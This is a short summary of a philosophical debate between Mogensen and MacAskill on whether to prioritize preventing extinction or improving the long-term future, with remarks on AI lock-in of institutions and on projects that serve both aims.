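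Mogensen worries that such work won't last, because later generations can undo changes to values or institutions, whereas extinction is permanent. MacAskill replies that advanced AI could make institutions permanent, which he considers more likely this century than extinction. Mogensen's instinct is that extinction is at least as likely, though he hasn't thought about it much. Their disagreement also depends on the definition of extinction, which in this debate meant the end of all intelligent life originating on Earth. If AI systems replaced humanity and built a civilization with moral value, that would not count as extinction, so MacAskill classes most AI safety work as improving the future.

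A participant called OscarD found it surprisingly hard to name important projects that would serve only one of the two aims. Developing superintelligent AI more cautiously could reduce the risk of extinction and also the risk that a few people seize power or that digital minds suffer. Asteroid defence, by contrast, mainly prevents extinction. If we become less confident that survival is good for its own sake, it loses some of its priority, while research into whether digital minds can suffer gains some.
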